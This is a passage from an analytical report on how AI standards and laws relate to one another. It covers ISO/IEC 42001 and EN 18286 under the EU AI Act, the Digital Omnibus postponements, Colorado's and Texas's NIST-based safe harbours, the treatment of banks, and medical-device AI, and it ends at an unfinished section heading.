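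The Joint Research Centre's brief gives further reasons. The Act applies to each AI system, from conception to use after sale, whereas ISO's documents mostly concern the organisation. A document that contains only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity, because it sets no requirements for a system to meet. The international standards that existed when the brief was written also did not cover many modern systems, including those built on generative AI.

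The brief is not an official position, but the European Commission reaches the same conclusion about ISO/IEC 42001 in its FAQ. The Commission writes that the standard helps to set up an AI management system, but that its goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system the Act requires.

JTC 21 had made a similar choice by 2024. According to a European Trade Union Confederation newsletter (ETUC, 2024), it declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC because of the "specificities of the European context". It also started work on its own quality management standard. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan*, a Joint Research Centre study (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela et al., 2023), had found that dedicated European standards were already due to fill many of the remaining gaps.

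### EN 18286, the European alternative

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. EN 18286, the European standard written for this article, went out for comment as draft prEN 18286 on 30 October 2025. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC announced the standard's publication in July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). EN 18286 was the first standard published in support of the Act.

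CEN-CENELEC already calls EN 18286 a harmonised standard, but it does not have that status in law until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists the standard as in force from 14 October 2026, but this does not establish that the Commission has cited it. It is unclear whether the Commission had done so by early December. A citation would have little practical effect for now, because the duty to have a quality management system does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

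It is also unclear whether a citation would create a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The Commission's request describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the system. Article 17 sets a duty for the provider and belongs to another part of the Act. But a provision added in 2026 refers to a presumption of conformity with that part too, so legislators seem to assume that a standard can provide one.

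The clause headings of CEN-CENELEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2025) show how the European standard differs from ISO's. The clause numbers may have changed in the published version.

| Requirement | ISO/IEC 42001 | Draft of EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties | The organisation considers them as part of its context (clause 4) | The provider identifies them and has a strategy for complying (4.2 and 4.4) |
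| Risk | The organisation assesses AI risks by its own criteria and, separately, impacts on people and society (6.1) | The provider addresses risks from the product (8.1) separately from risks to its management system (6.1) |
| Monitoring after sale | A control on operation and monitoring (A.6.2.6) | Post-market monitoring (9.4) |
| Incidents | A plan for telling users (A.8.4) | Reporting serious incidents (9.5) |

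The CEN-CENELEC draft and ISO/IEC 42001 treat legal duties differently because they define success differently. In the draft, quality can mean compliance with all the AI Act requirements that apply to providers. An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 pursues its own AI policy and objectives. It has to take the law into account, but an auditor who certifies its management system does not certify that its products are lawful.

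The draft has one clause for the risk that the quality management system fails, for example because nobody trained the new test manager, and another for the risk that an AI product harms someone even when the management system works as designed. It contains explicit requirements to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an annex describes how to consult people whose fundamental rights an AI system might affect.

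The last two rows of the table correspond to specific legal duties. Under the Act, the provider must collect and analyse data on its system's performance throughout the system's life, and report serious incidents to the authorities, in most cases within 15 days. The two ISO/IEC 42001 controls would help the recruitment company notice when its software malfunctions and warn employers. However, they do not require it to notify an authority, and a certified company may have left out either control.

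The documents still have much in common. Both cover staff competence, suppliers, data and regular reviews, and another annex to the draft matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. A provider can add the European requirements to the quality management system it already has instead of setting up a separate one for the AI Act. The 2026 amendments also let all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form of quality management that was previously limited to the very smallest companies.

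### What a certified recruitment company still has to do

The company's software is high-risk because the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. Before selling a new version once the duties apply, the company has to:

- identify how this software could harm applicants, reduce the risks, and test whether the measures work (Article 9);
- check that the training and test data suit the applicants whom the software will rank, and look for bias in them (Article 10);
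- write technical documentation for the software and make it log events automatically (Articles 11 and 12);
- tell employers how to interpret the scores and when the software is likely to be wrong (Article 13);
- give recruiters a workable way to notice and overrule bad rankings (Article 14);
- reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and state the accuracy in the instructions (Article 15);
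- add whatever Article 17 requires and its ISO management system lacks;
- carry out the conformity assessment, sign a declaration of conformity, apply the CE mark and register the software in an EU database (Articles 43 and 47 to 49).

After the sale, it has to monitor the software and report serious incidents.

ISO certification makes several of these tasks easier. The company probably has a procedure for checking data, records of who is qualified to do what, and an impact assessment that lists the groups a wrong ranking could harm. It may also have run good bias tests, whose results would count as evidence under the Act. But the certificate does not establish that the company ran the right tests on this version of the software, or that the software passed.

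Nobody outside the company has to check this before the sale. Among the stand-alone uses on the Act's list, only biometric systems currently involve notified bodies, so a recruitment company assesses itself. The company and its customers could easily come to treat the ISO certificate as the outside check that the Act does not require. An employer should therefore ask for the test results as well.

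Compliance with another EU law can sometimes count as compliance with part of the AI Act. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of products with digital elements, a manufacturer declares that its product meets certain security requirements. If the recruitment software falls under that law and meets its conditions, authorities must also treat it as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, to the extent that the declaration covers that requirement. This recognition is one-way and applies to a specific requirement for the same product. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, by contrast, applies to an organisation, and nobody has established which of the AI Act's requirements it could replace.

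### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

Most of the standards are late. By September 2024, CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays to the Commission. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre attributed the delays to the difficulty of agreeing on what each standard should cover. Euronews (2025) reported in April that the standards due that August would not be ready until 2026. In June, the Commission issued a revised request that still set a deadline of 31 August 2025, about ten weeks away.

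In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures that allowed them to publish a delayed draft without the formal vote if national bodies approved it at the enquiry stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that JTC 21 would then deal with any comments in the next version. A smaller group would finish the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. EN 18286 seems to have gone through a formal vote anyway.

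The measures did not solve the problem. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several standards are now due by April 2027 and that the Commission is drafting interim guidelines in case the standards are late again. The Commission's request for the standards expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend it. Guidelines would help companies understand the law but would not create a presumption of conformity. The Commission can create one without CEN and CENELEC by adopting its own technical rules, called common specifications.

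The Digital Omnibus on AI then postponed the high-risk duties by sixteen months for stand-alone systems and by a year for AI built into regulated products. In the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the legislators blame late standards, guidance and common specifications, delays in setting up national authorities, and the extra cost of complying without this support. They also describe the burden on companies as heavier than expected, in a passage reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

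The Act's requirements did not depend on the standards, so a company could have complied without them. But it would have had to decide for itself what counts as, for example, sufficiently representative data, and national authorities might have disagreed about the answer. The legislators judged that this uncertainty justified a delay. Danish Standards, which runs JTC 21's secretariat, likewise explains in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* that companies should have the standards before the duties apply.

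### What was postponed and what went ahead

The Omnibus left many of the Act's other dates in place and added some new duties.

| Applies from | Duty |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; measures to improve staff's knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
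| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI for child sexual abuse material and for intimate images made without consent; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

For the recruitment company, the postponed duties include nearly everything that would show whether its ranking software treats applicants fairly. The law firm COBALT reminded companies that the transparency duties had not been postponed. If the company also sells a chatbot that interviews applicants, the chatbot must therefore already identify itself as AI, but this disclosure does not protect applicants against biased scores.

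Until the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the company may test for bias, but the Act does not require it to. The Omnibus lets providers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias when other data is not enough and strict safeguards are in place. Legislators wanted this permission to apply early so that providers could prepare for the high-risk duties. EU law on discrimination and data protection already applies to recruitment, but it mostly helps people after something has gone wrong and they have found out.

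The postponement will also have effects after December 2027, because a high-risk system that is already on sale when the duties start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. According to EUR-Lex, selling a single unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. The recruitment company could therefore release its software in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

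New product laws commonly exempt existing products, which spares companies from redesigning everything at once. But this exemption gives providers a reason to launch early and to put off significant improvements, including those that would make a system safer. AI software changes often, which should limit the problem, but much will depend on what authorities count as a significant change.

Evidence of what companies did with the extra time is hard to find. Some may have stopped preparing, while others may have carried on because large customers asked them to or because they had already hired the staff.

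### Whether Europe should have its own standards

The best argument for separate standards is that an inadequate standard would create an unreliable presumption of conformity. If the Commission cited ISO/IEC 42001 as it stands, the recruitment company could claim the presumption based on its procedures. An authority would then have to prove that the software was unlawful, perhaps without any test results. The Commission's review and Annex Z are meant to prevent this.

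Separate standards also give the public somewhat more influence. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and in 2024 the Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. A job applicant rejected by an algorithm therefore has a better claim to read these standards than to read ISO's. But private bodies still write them. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about how transparently the Commission handles the adoption of AI standards, and the Commission had to respond to an inquiry. Publishing drafts before dealing with all the comments makes this criticism harder to answer.

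Critics can object to the European additions on grounds of cost and trade. A company that sells in Europe, Japan and the United States would prefer one standard for all its customers, and each addition means more documents and audits. Under World Trade Organization rules, standards bodies are supposed to start from international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. The EU can argue that ISO/IEC 42001 is inappropriate for protecting individuals, but a foreign exporter may still see EN 18286 as a trade barrier. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, warns that European companies also risk falling behind without balanced standards and an inclusive process for writing them.

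Some countries outside the EU will also adopt EN 18286. Members of CEN and CENELEC must adopt European standards unaltered as national ones, and they include the national standards bodies of the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye. A British company will be able to use the same text at home and for its exports, although following it creates no presumption of conformity under British law.

The delay is probably the most serious drawback so far, but adopting ISO/IEC 42001 would have done little to prevent it. That standard deals mainly with quality management, one of the ten areas in the Commission's request, and its European counterpart was the first to be finished. To save much time, the EU would also have had to accept international documents in other areas, such as risk management. Joint Research Centre researchers found that ISO and IEC's objectives and definitions in that area were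 very different from what the Act needs.

The case for separate standards is therefore strong where the text determines which harms count and how a company must test for them, but weaker for matters such as document control and staff competence, where ISO's wording would often be adequate. The Joint Research Centre suggested that the European standard refer to suitable clauses of ISO/IEC 42001. The more of these clauses EN 18286 reuses, the less a certified company has to add, but nobody appears to have measured how much extra work remains.

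The EU avoids one gap by not giving ISO/IEC 42001 a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. However, the postponement and the exemption for existing systems leave another gap wherever no other law covers the risk. EN 18286 and ISO's standard converge somewhat as documents. There is no documented forum shopping.

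## Laws that accept compliance with another framework: Colorado, Texas and EU banking

Some laws accept compliance with outside rules, although the EU has not given ISO/IEC 42001 a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. Colorado and Texas both wrote NIST's work into safe harbours, provisions that protect a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. The AI Act itself lets banks fulfil some duties by following banking rules that already apply to them. All three provisions can affect a credit-scoring system, and small differences in their wording determine how much a company has to do.

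### What Colorado's defence required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required companies that build or use high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by those systems. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it. A company that the attorney general sued had a defence if it could show two things:

- It had discovered and cured the violation through feedback that it encouraged from users or deployers, through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave), or through an internal review.
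- It otherwise complied with the latest version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and with ISO/IEC 42001, with another recognised framework at least equivalent to the law's own requirements, or with a framework that the attorney general had designated.

Suppose the credit-scoring company had asked the banks that use its model to report problems, and one bank reported that the model marked down applicants who receive disability benefits. The company retrained the model, but the attorney general sued over the earlier scores. The company would have had to show that the bank's report led to the fix and that, apart from this fault, it followed both frameworks. If it had learned of the fault only from the lawsuit, the defence would have failed.

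The bill joined NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 with "and", so a company could not comply with only the easier one. The company also had the burden of proving compliance. An ISO certificate would have helped with ISO/IEC 42001, although the bill did not mention certificates. NIST's framework has no certificate, so the company would have had to present its own records, including a risk tolerance that it had set itself.

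A company could have proposed a cheaper framework, but it would have had to show that the framework was at least equivalent to the law, so this option offered little savings. It could have saved more by following NIST's framework superficially, since nobody has defined full compliance with it.

The frameworks also appeared in the duties of deployers, such as a bank that uses the credit model. A deployer needed a risk-management programme that was reasonable in light of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, and any one of these was enough. If the deployer also met its other duties, such as a yearly impact assessment, the law presumed that it had taken reasonable care, and the attorney general would have had to prove otherwise. An impact assessment that the bank had written for another law also counted if it was "reasonably similar in scope and effect".

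Colorado's law referred to the latest version of NIST's framework, which allowed a federal agency to change the conditions of a state defence. This could have become awkward, because the law was about discrimination and the White House has told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

A bank could avoid all the state's requirements if examiners already checked it under published guidance on high-risk AI. The guidance had to be at least as strict as the state law and require regular audits for discrimination. The OCC's later framework for examiners would not have qualified, because it sets no requirements for banks. The clause for insurers was looser. On a literal reading, an insurer complied with the AI law simply by being subject to the state's insurance rules on algorithms, whether or not it obeyed them.

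### The law that replaced it

No company ever used the Colorado defence. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). The state replaced the law in May, before it was due to take effect on 30 June. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored the replacement, called the old law "pretty aggressive" in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (CBS News, 2026).

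The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) has no defence for companies that follow NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The law firm ArentFox Schiff notes in *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* that the new law also drops the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments. The defence was probably no longer needed after those changes, because a risk-management framework can help a company prove that it took reasonable care but isn't necessary to prove that it sent a notice, which the company can simply produce.

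Most of the new duties require companies to disclose information. The credit-scoring company must tell lenders what its model is for, what kinds of data the model was trained on, what its known limitations are, and how a person should review its scores. A lender must tell applicants that it uses such a system. If the lender refuses someone, it has 30 days to explain the system's role in the decision. The applicant can then have wrong data corrected and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

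The Colorado General Assembly kept some one-way recognition. Federal law already requires lenders to send a notice to people they refuse credit, and a lender need not send a second one for Colorado if the federal notice also contains everything Colorado asks for. Insurers subject to the state's insurance rules on algorithms still count as compliant in their insurance business, but the legislature removed the general clause for banks.

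Companies now get a chance to correct mistakes whether or not they follow a framework. If the attorney general thinks a company can cure a violation, the company has 60 days to do so before a lawsuit. Companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly can lose this protection, which expires for all companies in 2030. ArentFox Schiff puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little staff time, the department will probably check few companies unless somebody complains.

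Colorado's new AI law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A company can still use its NIST or ISO records to defend itself against a discrimination claim, but the AI law gives those records no special weight.

Colorado's defence never took effect, so it produced no gap or forum shopping. It isn't an example of convergence either, because the repeal moved the state's requirements away from those of NIST and ISO.

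### The narrower role of NIST in Texas

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, bans particular uses of AI and imposes few general duties on private companies. For credit scoring, the main ban is on developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A worse outcome for a protected group does not prove intent by itself. If the credit model marks down disabled applicants without the company intending it, the company has probably not broken this law, although it may have broken older lending or discrimination laws.

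A company is not liable if it discovers its violation in one of four ways:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes that a violation has occurred;
- testing, including adversarial testing;
- following guidelines set by state agencies;
- an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

The NIST condition applies only to the last of these. A company that finds the problem through testing or a complaint does not need to follow any framework.

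| | Colorado's repealed defence | Texas's defence |
|---|---|---|
| NIST document | AI Risk Management Framework, latest version, together with ISO/IEC 42001 | Generative AI profile, latest version |
| Other frameworks | Recognised and at least equivalent to the law, or designated by the attorney general | Any that is nationally or internationally recognised |
| Degree of compliance | "In compliance" | "Substantially complies" |
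| When a company needs a framework | Always | Only if an internal review found the violation |
| Curing the violation | Part of the defence | Not mentioned in the defence |

NIST's generative AI profile is an odd choice for a conventional credit score because its twelve risk areas are either particular to generative AI or made worse by it, and the credit-scoring company may use an ordinary statistical model. The company can choose another framework, and Texas does not require it to be as strict as NIST's or as the law itself. Texas therefore gives a company much more freedom than Colorado did to choose the cheapest accepted framework, though it may be cheaper still to use no framework and rely on a complaint or a test.

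No outside body has to examine the company's compliance beforehand. If a consumer files a complaint through the attorney general's website, the attorney general can demand a description of the system, its training data, its known limitations and the measures the company uses to judge the system's performance. Some of these descriptions need only be "high-level", but the attorney general can also ask for other relevant documents. A court would ultimately decide whether the company had substantially complied.

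The missing cure requirement matters less because a separate provision gives every company 60 days after a notice from the attorney general to cure the violation, document how it did so and change its internal policies. A company that does all this avoids a lawsuit; otherwise it can face a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation or $80,000 to $200,000 for an uncurable one. On a literal reading, a company that found its own violation and left it alone could still use the defence, though a court might well reject that reading.

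It is also hard to see how a company would discover through testing that it had intended to discriminate. The defence makes more sense for a large company whose managers learn that one team has deliberately built something unlawful. The ordinary problem in credit scoring is a bias that nobody intended or noticed. The ban is unlikely to apply to that, so the company has little need of the defence.

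A federally insured bank satisfies the ban on discrimination if it complies with all federal and state banking laws. This clause does not extend to a bank's suppliers, whereas the clause for insurers expressly includes the developers of their AI systems. The credit-scoring company would therefore have to defend itself under the ordinary rules even when its customer is a bank.

The Texas law lets companies choose the framework most favorable to them, but there is no documented example of a company doing so. It also leaves unintended discrimination to other laws, so there is a gap only where none of those laws applies.

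### Which duties banks can meet under the AI Act

Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 17*, a bank or other financial institution meets most of the AI Act's duty to have a quality management system if it complies with the rules on internal governance in EU financial services law. Those rules count towards:

- the strategy for complying with the AI Act;
- procedures for design, development, testing and validation;
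- the use of technical specifications and standards;
- data management and record-keeping;
- communication with authorities, customers and others;
- resources, and the responsibilities of managers and staff.

They do not count towards:

- the risk-management system under Article 9;
- monitoring the system after it goes into use, under Article 72;
- reporting serious incidents, under Article 73.

The provision covers only the quality management system. When the postponed duties take effect for credit scoring in December 2027, a bank that has built its own credit model will still have to meet the Act's requirements for the model itself, including those on data, human oversight and accuracy.

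A bank also has to comply with the governance rules to benefit, which is stricter than Colorado's treatment of insurers, who only had to be subject to the insurance rules. The bank's evidence is the policies, records and committee decisions it already keeps for its supervisor, who is well placed to check them. The bank cannot choose a less demanding framework, because financial services law determines which governance rules apply to it. It also has to take account of harmonised standards, so EN 18286 or another standard could still influence how it organises its work.

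The credit-scoring company cannot use this provision when it sells the same model to the bank because it is not a financial institution, so it needs its own full quality management system. The bank is then a deployer. A recital reproduced by the Future of Life Institute describes a similar limited exception to the deployer's duty to monitor the system, and extends the arrangement to insurers and some other financial institutions.

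The exceptions for risk management, monitoring and incidents are sensible because a bank's interests differ from those of its applicants. A bank loses money when its model approves people who do not repay, but it rarely finds out when the model refuses someone who would have repaid. Good internal governance can therefore protect the bank from bad loans while leaving mistaken refusals undetected.

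The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that writes detailed rules for banks, has compared the AI Act with existing rules for banks and payment firms, concentrating on creditworthiness and credit scoring. In a letter to the European Commission, the EBA described how EU financial services law already addresses key requirements of the AI Act, according to the law firm Linklaters in *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*. The comparison is in effect a regulator's crosswalk, but only the Act can make compliance with a banking rule count towards compliance with it.

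Linklaters also reports that the European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, found only a few firms that applied data management standards effectively and adapted them to AI models. Data management is one of the areas where the AI Act accepts compliance with banking rules in place of its own quality management requirements. A bank could therefore have acceptable general data procedures that are unlikely to reveal, for example, that its training data contain too few young borrowers. Checks under the Act's separate requirement for training data should catch this problem, provided they cover the model and not just the procedures.

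The provision for banks may leave a gap in data management, but a narrow one, because the Act's requirements for the model still apply. It does not let banks choose whichever framework suits them better, and its reference to harmonised standards could bring the frameworks somewhat closer together.

### The same credit model before US bank examiners

An American bank that uses the credit model has no comparable provision to rely on, because the United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. SR 26-2, the federal banking agencies' joint guidance on model risk issued in April 2026, can cover a conventional credit score but leaves out generative and agentic AI.

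*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that this exclusion made it harder for regulators to discuss the risks of AI agents with banks and to compare banks. Hsu is a former acting head of the OCC. The draft appeared in September, two months before the OCC published its framework for examiners. That framework gives examiners a common set of topics, but banks still lack an agreed way to test an agent and report the results.

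The draft proposes a profile for each agent a bank uses. For example, an agent that handles loan applications might pull credit records, verify the applicant's income and fill in the form, with a person approving each entry before the agent writes it to the bank's system. Its profile would record how independently it works, where it may operate, which actions it may take and what controls contain it. At the first level, the bank compiles the profile from its own evidence. At the second, it tests the agent in the bank's own environment, and at the third, a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests. Changing the model or adding a new tool could invalidate the profile.

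This evidence is more specific than what either state's safe harbour requires, because it concerns one system in one setting and the system can fail the tests. But Hsu and colleagues limit the profile to operational reliability and leave out fairness and explainability. A loan agent could stay within all its permitted limits, pass an independent assessment and still treat some applicants unfairly. If a lender offered the profile as proof of fair treatment and a regulator accepted it, the regulator would be relying on an assessment that did not cover fairness.

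### Do safe harbours reward safety work or paperwork?

Supporters of safe harbours can argue that companies will do more if they know what counts as enough. "Reasonable care" is vague, especially for a small company without specialist lawyers, and a named framework gives it something definite to follow. The state also avoids writing another set of rules. BBB National Programs' *Colorado's Second Potential Gold Rush* (2024) compares Colorado's defence with an earlier defence in Tennessee's privacy law for companies whose voluntary privacy programmes align with a NIST framework and meet other criteria.

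Another argument for the defence is that it reduced a disincentive to look for problems. Colorado's 2024 law required a company to notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that its system had caused discrimination, so testing could get a company into trouble that a competitor avoided by not testing. The defence gave a company that found and cured the fault a way to escape liability.

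Critics can reply that such laws reward companies for paperwork. The credit-scoring company could document every subcategory of NIST's framework, set a generous tolerance for differences between groups, and leave the model unchanged. An attorney general with few staff would find it much easier to check that the documents exist than to test the model.

This criticism is weaker against Colorado's defence than against a law that accepts a framework alone, because the company also had to cure the violation and could not rely on documentation alone. However, the defence did not specify whether the cure had to cover people the model had already refused. It also did not block claims under other laws, so those people could still have sued for discrimination.

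Neither argument has much force in Texas, where the framework matters little. A company gains nothing from adopting NIST's profile if it can rely on tests or complaints instead. This may be the better incentive, since an adversarial test reveals more about a credit model than a policy document does, but it makes the law a poor way to spread NIST's framework.

There is hardly any evidence from practice to settle the matter. Some companies may have adopted the frameworks between 2024 and 2026 to prepare for Colorado's law, but many had other reasons. Dhiman writes that US agencies and government buyers increasingly treat NIST's framework as an expected baseline, which makes the separate effect of a safe harbour hard to measure. Certification has a longer history and has been studied more.

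It is unclear whether any company has relied on the Texas defence. Its effects could be hard to see, because a company that cures a violation within 60 days never has to argue its case in court, and the law's enforcement provisions do not require the attorney general to publish how often this happens. Colorado's new law, by contrast, requires its attorney general to report each year from January 2028 how many lawsuits the office has filed, how many companies it has given time to cure a violation, and how many of those companies failed to do so.

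## Medical devices that contain AI

EU device law requires a notified body to assess most medical software, and the AI Act uses the same assessment for its own requirements. The credit-scoring and recruitment companies, by contrast, can mostly assess their own products under the AI Act. Countries have also accepted one another's medical device certificates and audits for decades, with some bad results.

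Suppose a company sells software to hospital radiology departments. The software checks each CT scan of the head for signs of bleeding as it arrives and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The radiologist still reads every scan. The main danger is that the software misses a bleed and the radiologist reads other scans first.

### The same software in Europe and the United States

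In the EU, the company starts with the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), which has applied since 2021. A separate regulation covers laboratory tests. The MDR sorts devices into four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs a diagnosis is at least class IIa, and higher if wrong information could seriously harm a patient, as a missed bleed could. The company therefore needs a notified body.

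This also makes the software high-risk under the AI Act. According to MDCG (2025), guidance endorsed by two groups of member-state representatives, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a medical device or a safety component of one, and device law must require a notified body to assess it. Being high-risk under the AI Act does not move the software into a higher device class.

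In the United States, the FDA decides whether the company can sell the software. In 2018 the agency created a category for software that sorts scans by urgency, after reviewing a product that alerts specialists to suspected strokes. Companies bring most later products in this category to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA's rule for the category requires performance tests with enough cases from important groups of patients, and from different kinds of scans, to estimate how well the software works for each.

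A company can use much of the same evidence in the EU and the United States, including its risk analysis, software documentation and clinical tests. But neither side accepts the other's approval. Even under the 1998 device annex, which never came into operation, the two sides would have shared only some of the assessment work.

### What the AI Act adds to device law

The two EU laws overlap heavily. Both require a quality management system, risk management throughout the product's life, technical documentation, cybersecurity and monitoring after sale. The AI Act adds requirements that mostly concern the model's users and the data used to develop it.

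| Subject | EU device law | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Harm to health and safety | Harm to fundamental rights, and risks from biased data |
| Data | Reliable clinical data that represent the intended patients | Checks for bias in the data used to train, tune and test the model |
| Records | A file on the software's design and performance | Automatic logs throughout the system's life |
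| Human control | Design that reduces errors in use | A way for people to oversee the system, and limits that it cannot override |
| After sale | Monitoring and incident reports by the manufacturer | Monitoring by the hospital, and checks on how the system interacts with other AI |

Some of these additions partly overlap with device law. Suppose the software misses more bleeds in patients over 80 because its training data included few patients that old. The clinical tests required under device law should already reveal this if they include enough older patients. The AI Act requires the company to look for the problem earlier, in the training data.

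Device law has no close equivalent to the AI Act's duties for hospitals. A hospital that uses the software is a deployer under the Act, and must monitor how the software works and inform the manufacturer where relevant. For example, a radiology department might notice that the software has flagged far fewer scans since the department bought a new scanner, which the manufacturer could easily miss.

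More human control does not always make a device safer. MDCG gives the example of a highly autonomous surgical system, which should not let a person intervene at a critical moment if doing so would put the patient at risk. The manufacturer has to decide in its risk assessment where an override helps.

### One assessment and one technical file

The AI Act lets manufacturers build its requirements into the procedures and documents they already keep under device law, and MDCG strongly encourages this. The company with the scan software can add data governance and human oversight to its existing quality management system, and it draws up a single technical file for both laws. Its notified body then checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the device assessment.

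This resembles a unified control list, except that the law provides for it. The company must still comply fully with both laws. If the technical file proves that the software detects bleeding accurately but contains nothing about how the company selected its training scans, the single assessment should expose the omission.

For devices in classes IIa and IIb, a notified body examines the technical files of only a representative sample, and MDCG confirms that the same sampling rules apply to AI. A company with one product can expect a full examination, but if it sells ten similar programs, the notified body may examine only one file before issuing a certificate for the group.

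Software that a hospital makes for its own use does not need a notified body if it meets certain conditions, so it is not high-risk under the AI Act. One condition is that the hospital can justify why no equivalent device on the market would meet its patients' specific needs well enough. So a hospital could not normally avoid the high-risk duties by copying the company's software, but it might avoid them by building a program for patients whom existing products serve poorly, such as newborns. MDCG acknowledges the possible risks and promises more guidance. The existing guidance is not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

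### Whether devices should stay under the AI Act

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed in the Digital Omnibus to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices and still apply them directly. But within a month, in December, it proposed a revision of device law that would have removed most of those duties.

The December proposal would have moved medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists EU product laws. The high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A. They mostly don't apply directly to products in Section B, but the Commission has to take them into account when it adopts detailed rules under the product law. In *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, the law firm Gleiss Lutz called the proposal a surprise after all the work on making the AI Act and medical device law fit together.

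The European Parliament also wanted to handle AI requirements within device law, but the Council, which represents member states, wanted both laws to apply in parallel. According to the manufacturers' association MedTech Europe, the Council's position prevailed. Under the agreement of 7 May 2026, devices stayed in Section A. Gleiss Lutz reports that, as a compromise, the Commission gained the power to limit how the AI Act applies where device law gives equivalent protection. If the Commission uses this power, compliance with device law will count towards compliance with the AI Act one requirement at a time, much as compliance with banking rules already does.

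Parliament approved the amendments in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and removed the overlap for machinery, according to a European Parliament press release. For medical devices, the main immediate change was a year's delay, to August 2028.

The dispute has since returned in the revision of device law. On 3 December 2026, Parliament's health committee approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On the same day, TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent tests could create new risks for patients. The Council resisted the exemption only months earlier, so it is uncertain how much of it will survive.

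Manufacturers want a single system for assessing devices. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* (Olbrechts, 2026), written on behalf of MedTech Europe, argues that a separate AI assessment would repeat work without making patients safer. A company that makes cancer-detection software, for example, already has to prove clinical validity and monitor its product. The paper also argues that assessors can judge the risks of AI properly only as part of the whole device. These are good arguments for a single assessment, which the AI Act already provides for. Manufacturers would still have to follow two laws, each with its own definitions and guidance.

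The assessors have a commercial interest in keeping tests compulsory, but their warning may still be right. Even some assessments that manufacturers welcome may be hard to carry out because, as Olbrechts concedes, some notified bodies lack the specialist skills to assess AI.

In *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), published by the health campaign group Health Action International, three academics argue from the patients' perspective that moving the safeguards into device law would make patients wait for detailed rules with no guaranteed date or content. This objection has lost some force now that the AI Act's duties for devices will not apply until 2028. Their stronger argument is that device law mainly regulates manufacturers, so without the AI Act hospitals would have no comparable duty to monitor the software and train staff to use it. Olbrechts shares the concern about a transition period and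 wants specific AI requirements in device law, with clear dates, but does not explain how device law would replace the duties on hospitals.

The proposed revision could also take some software out of the high-risk group without amending the AI Act. It would make class I the default for most medical software. Ordinary class I software needs no notified body, so it would not be high-risk under the AI Act. The scan software would probably stay in a higher class because a missed bleed is so serious. Gleiss Lutz doubts that much software would end up in class I, because the wording still allows a higher class even for use in non-serious situations.

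Once the high-risk duties apply, the two laws together will leave few gaps in coverage for commercial devices, though there may be one for in-house software. The single technical file brings the documentation for the two laws closer together. Companies cannot choose between the laws, and there is no evidence of forum shopping.

### When one certificate opened every European market

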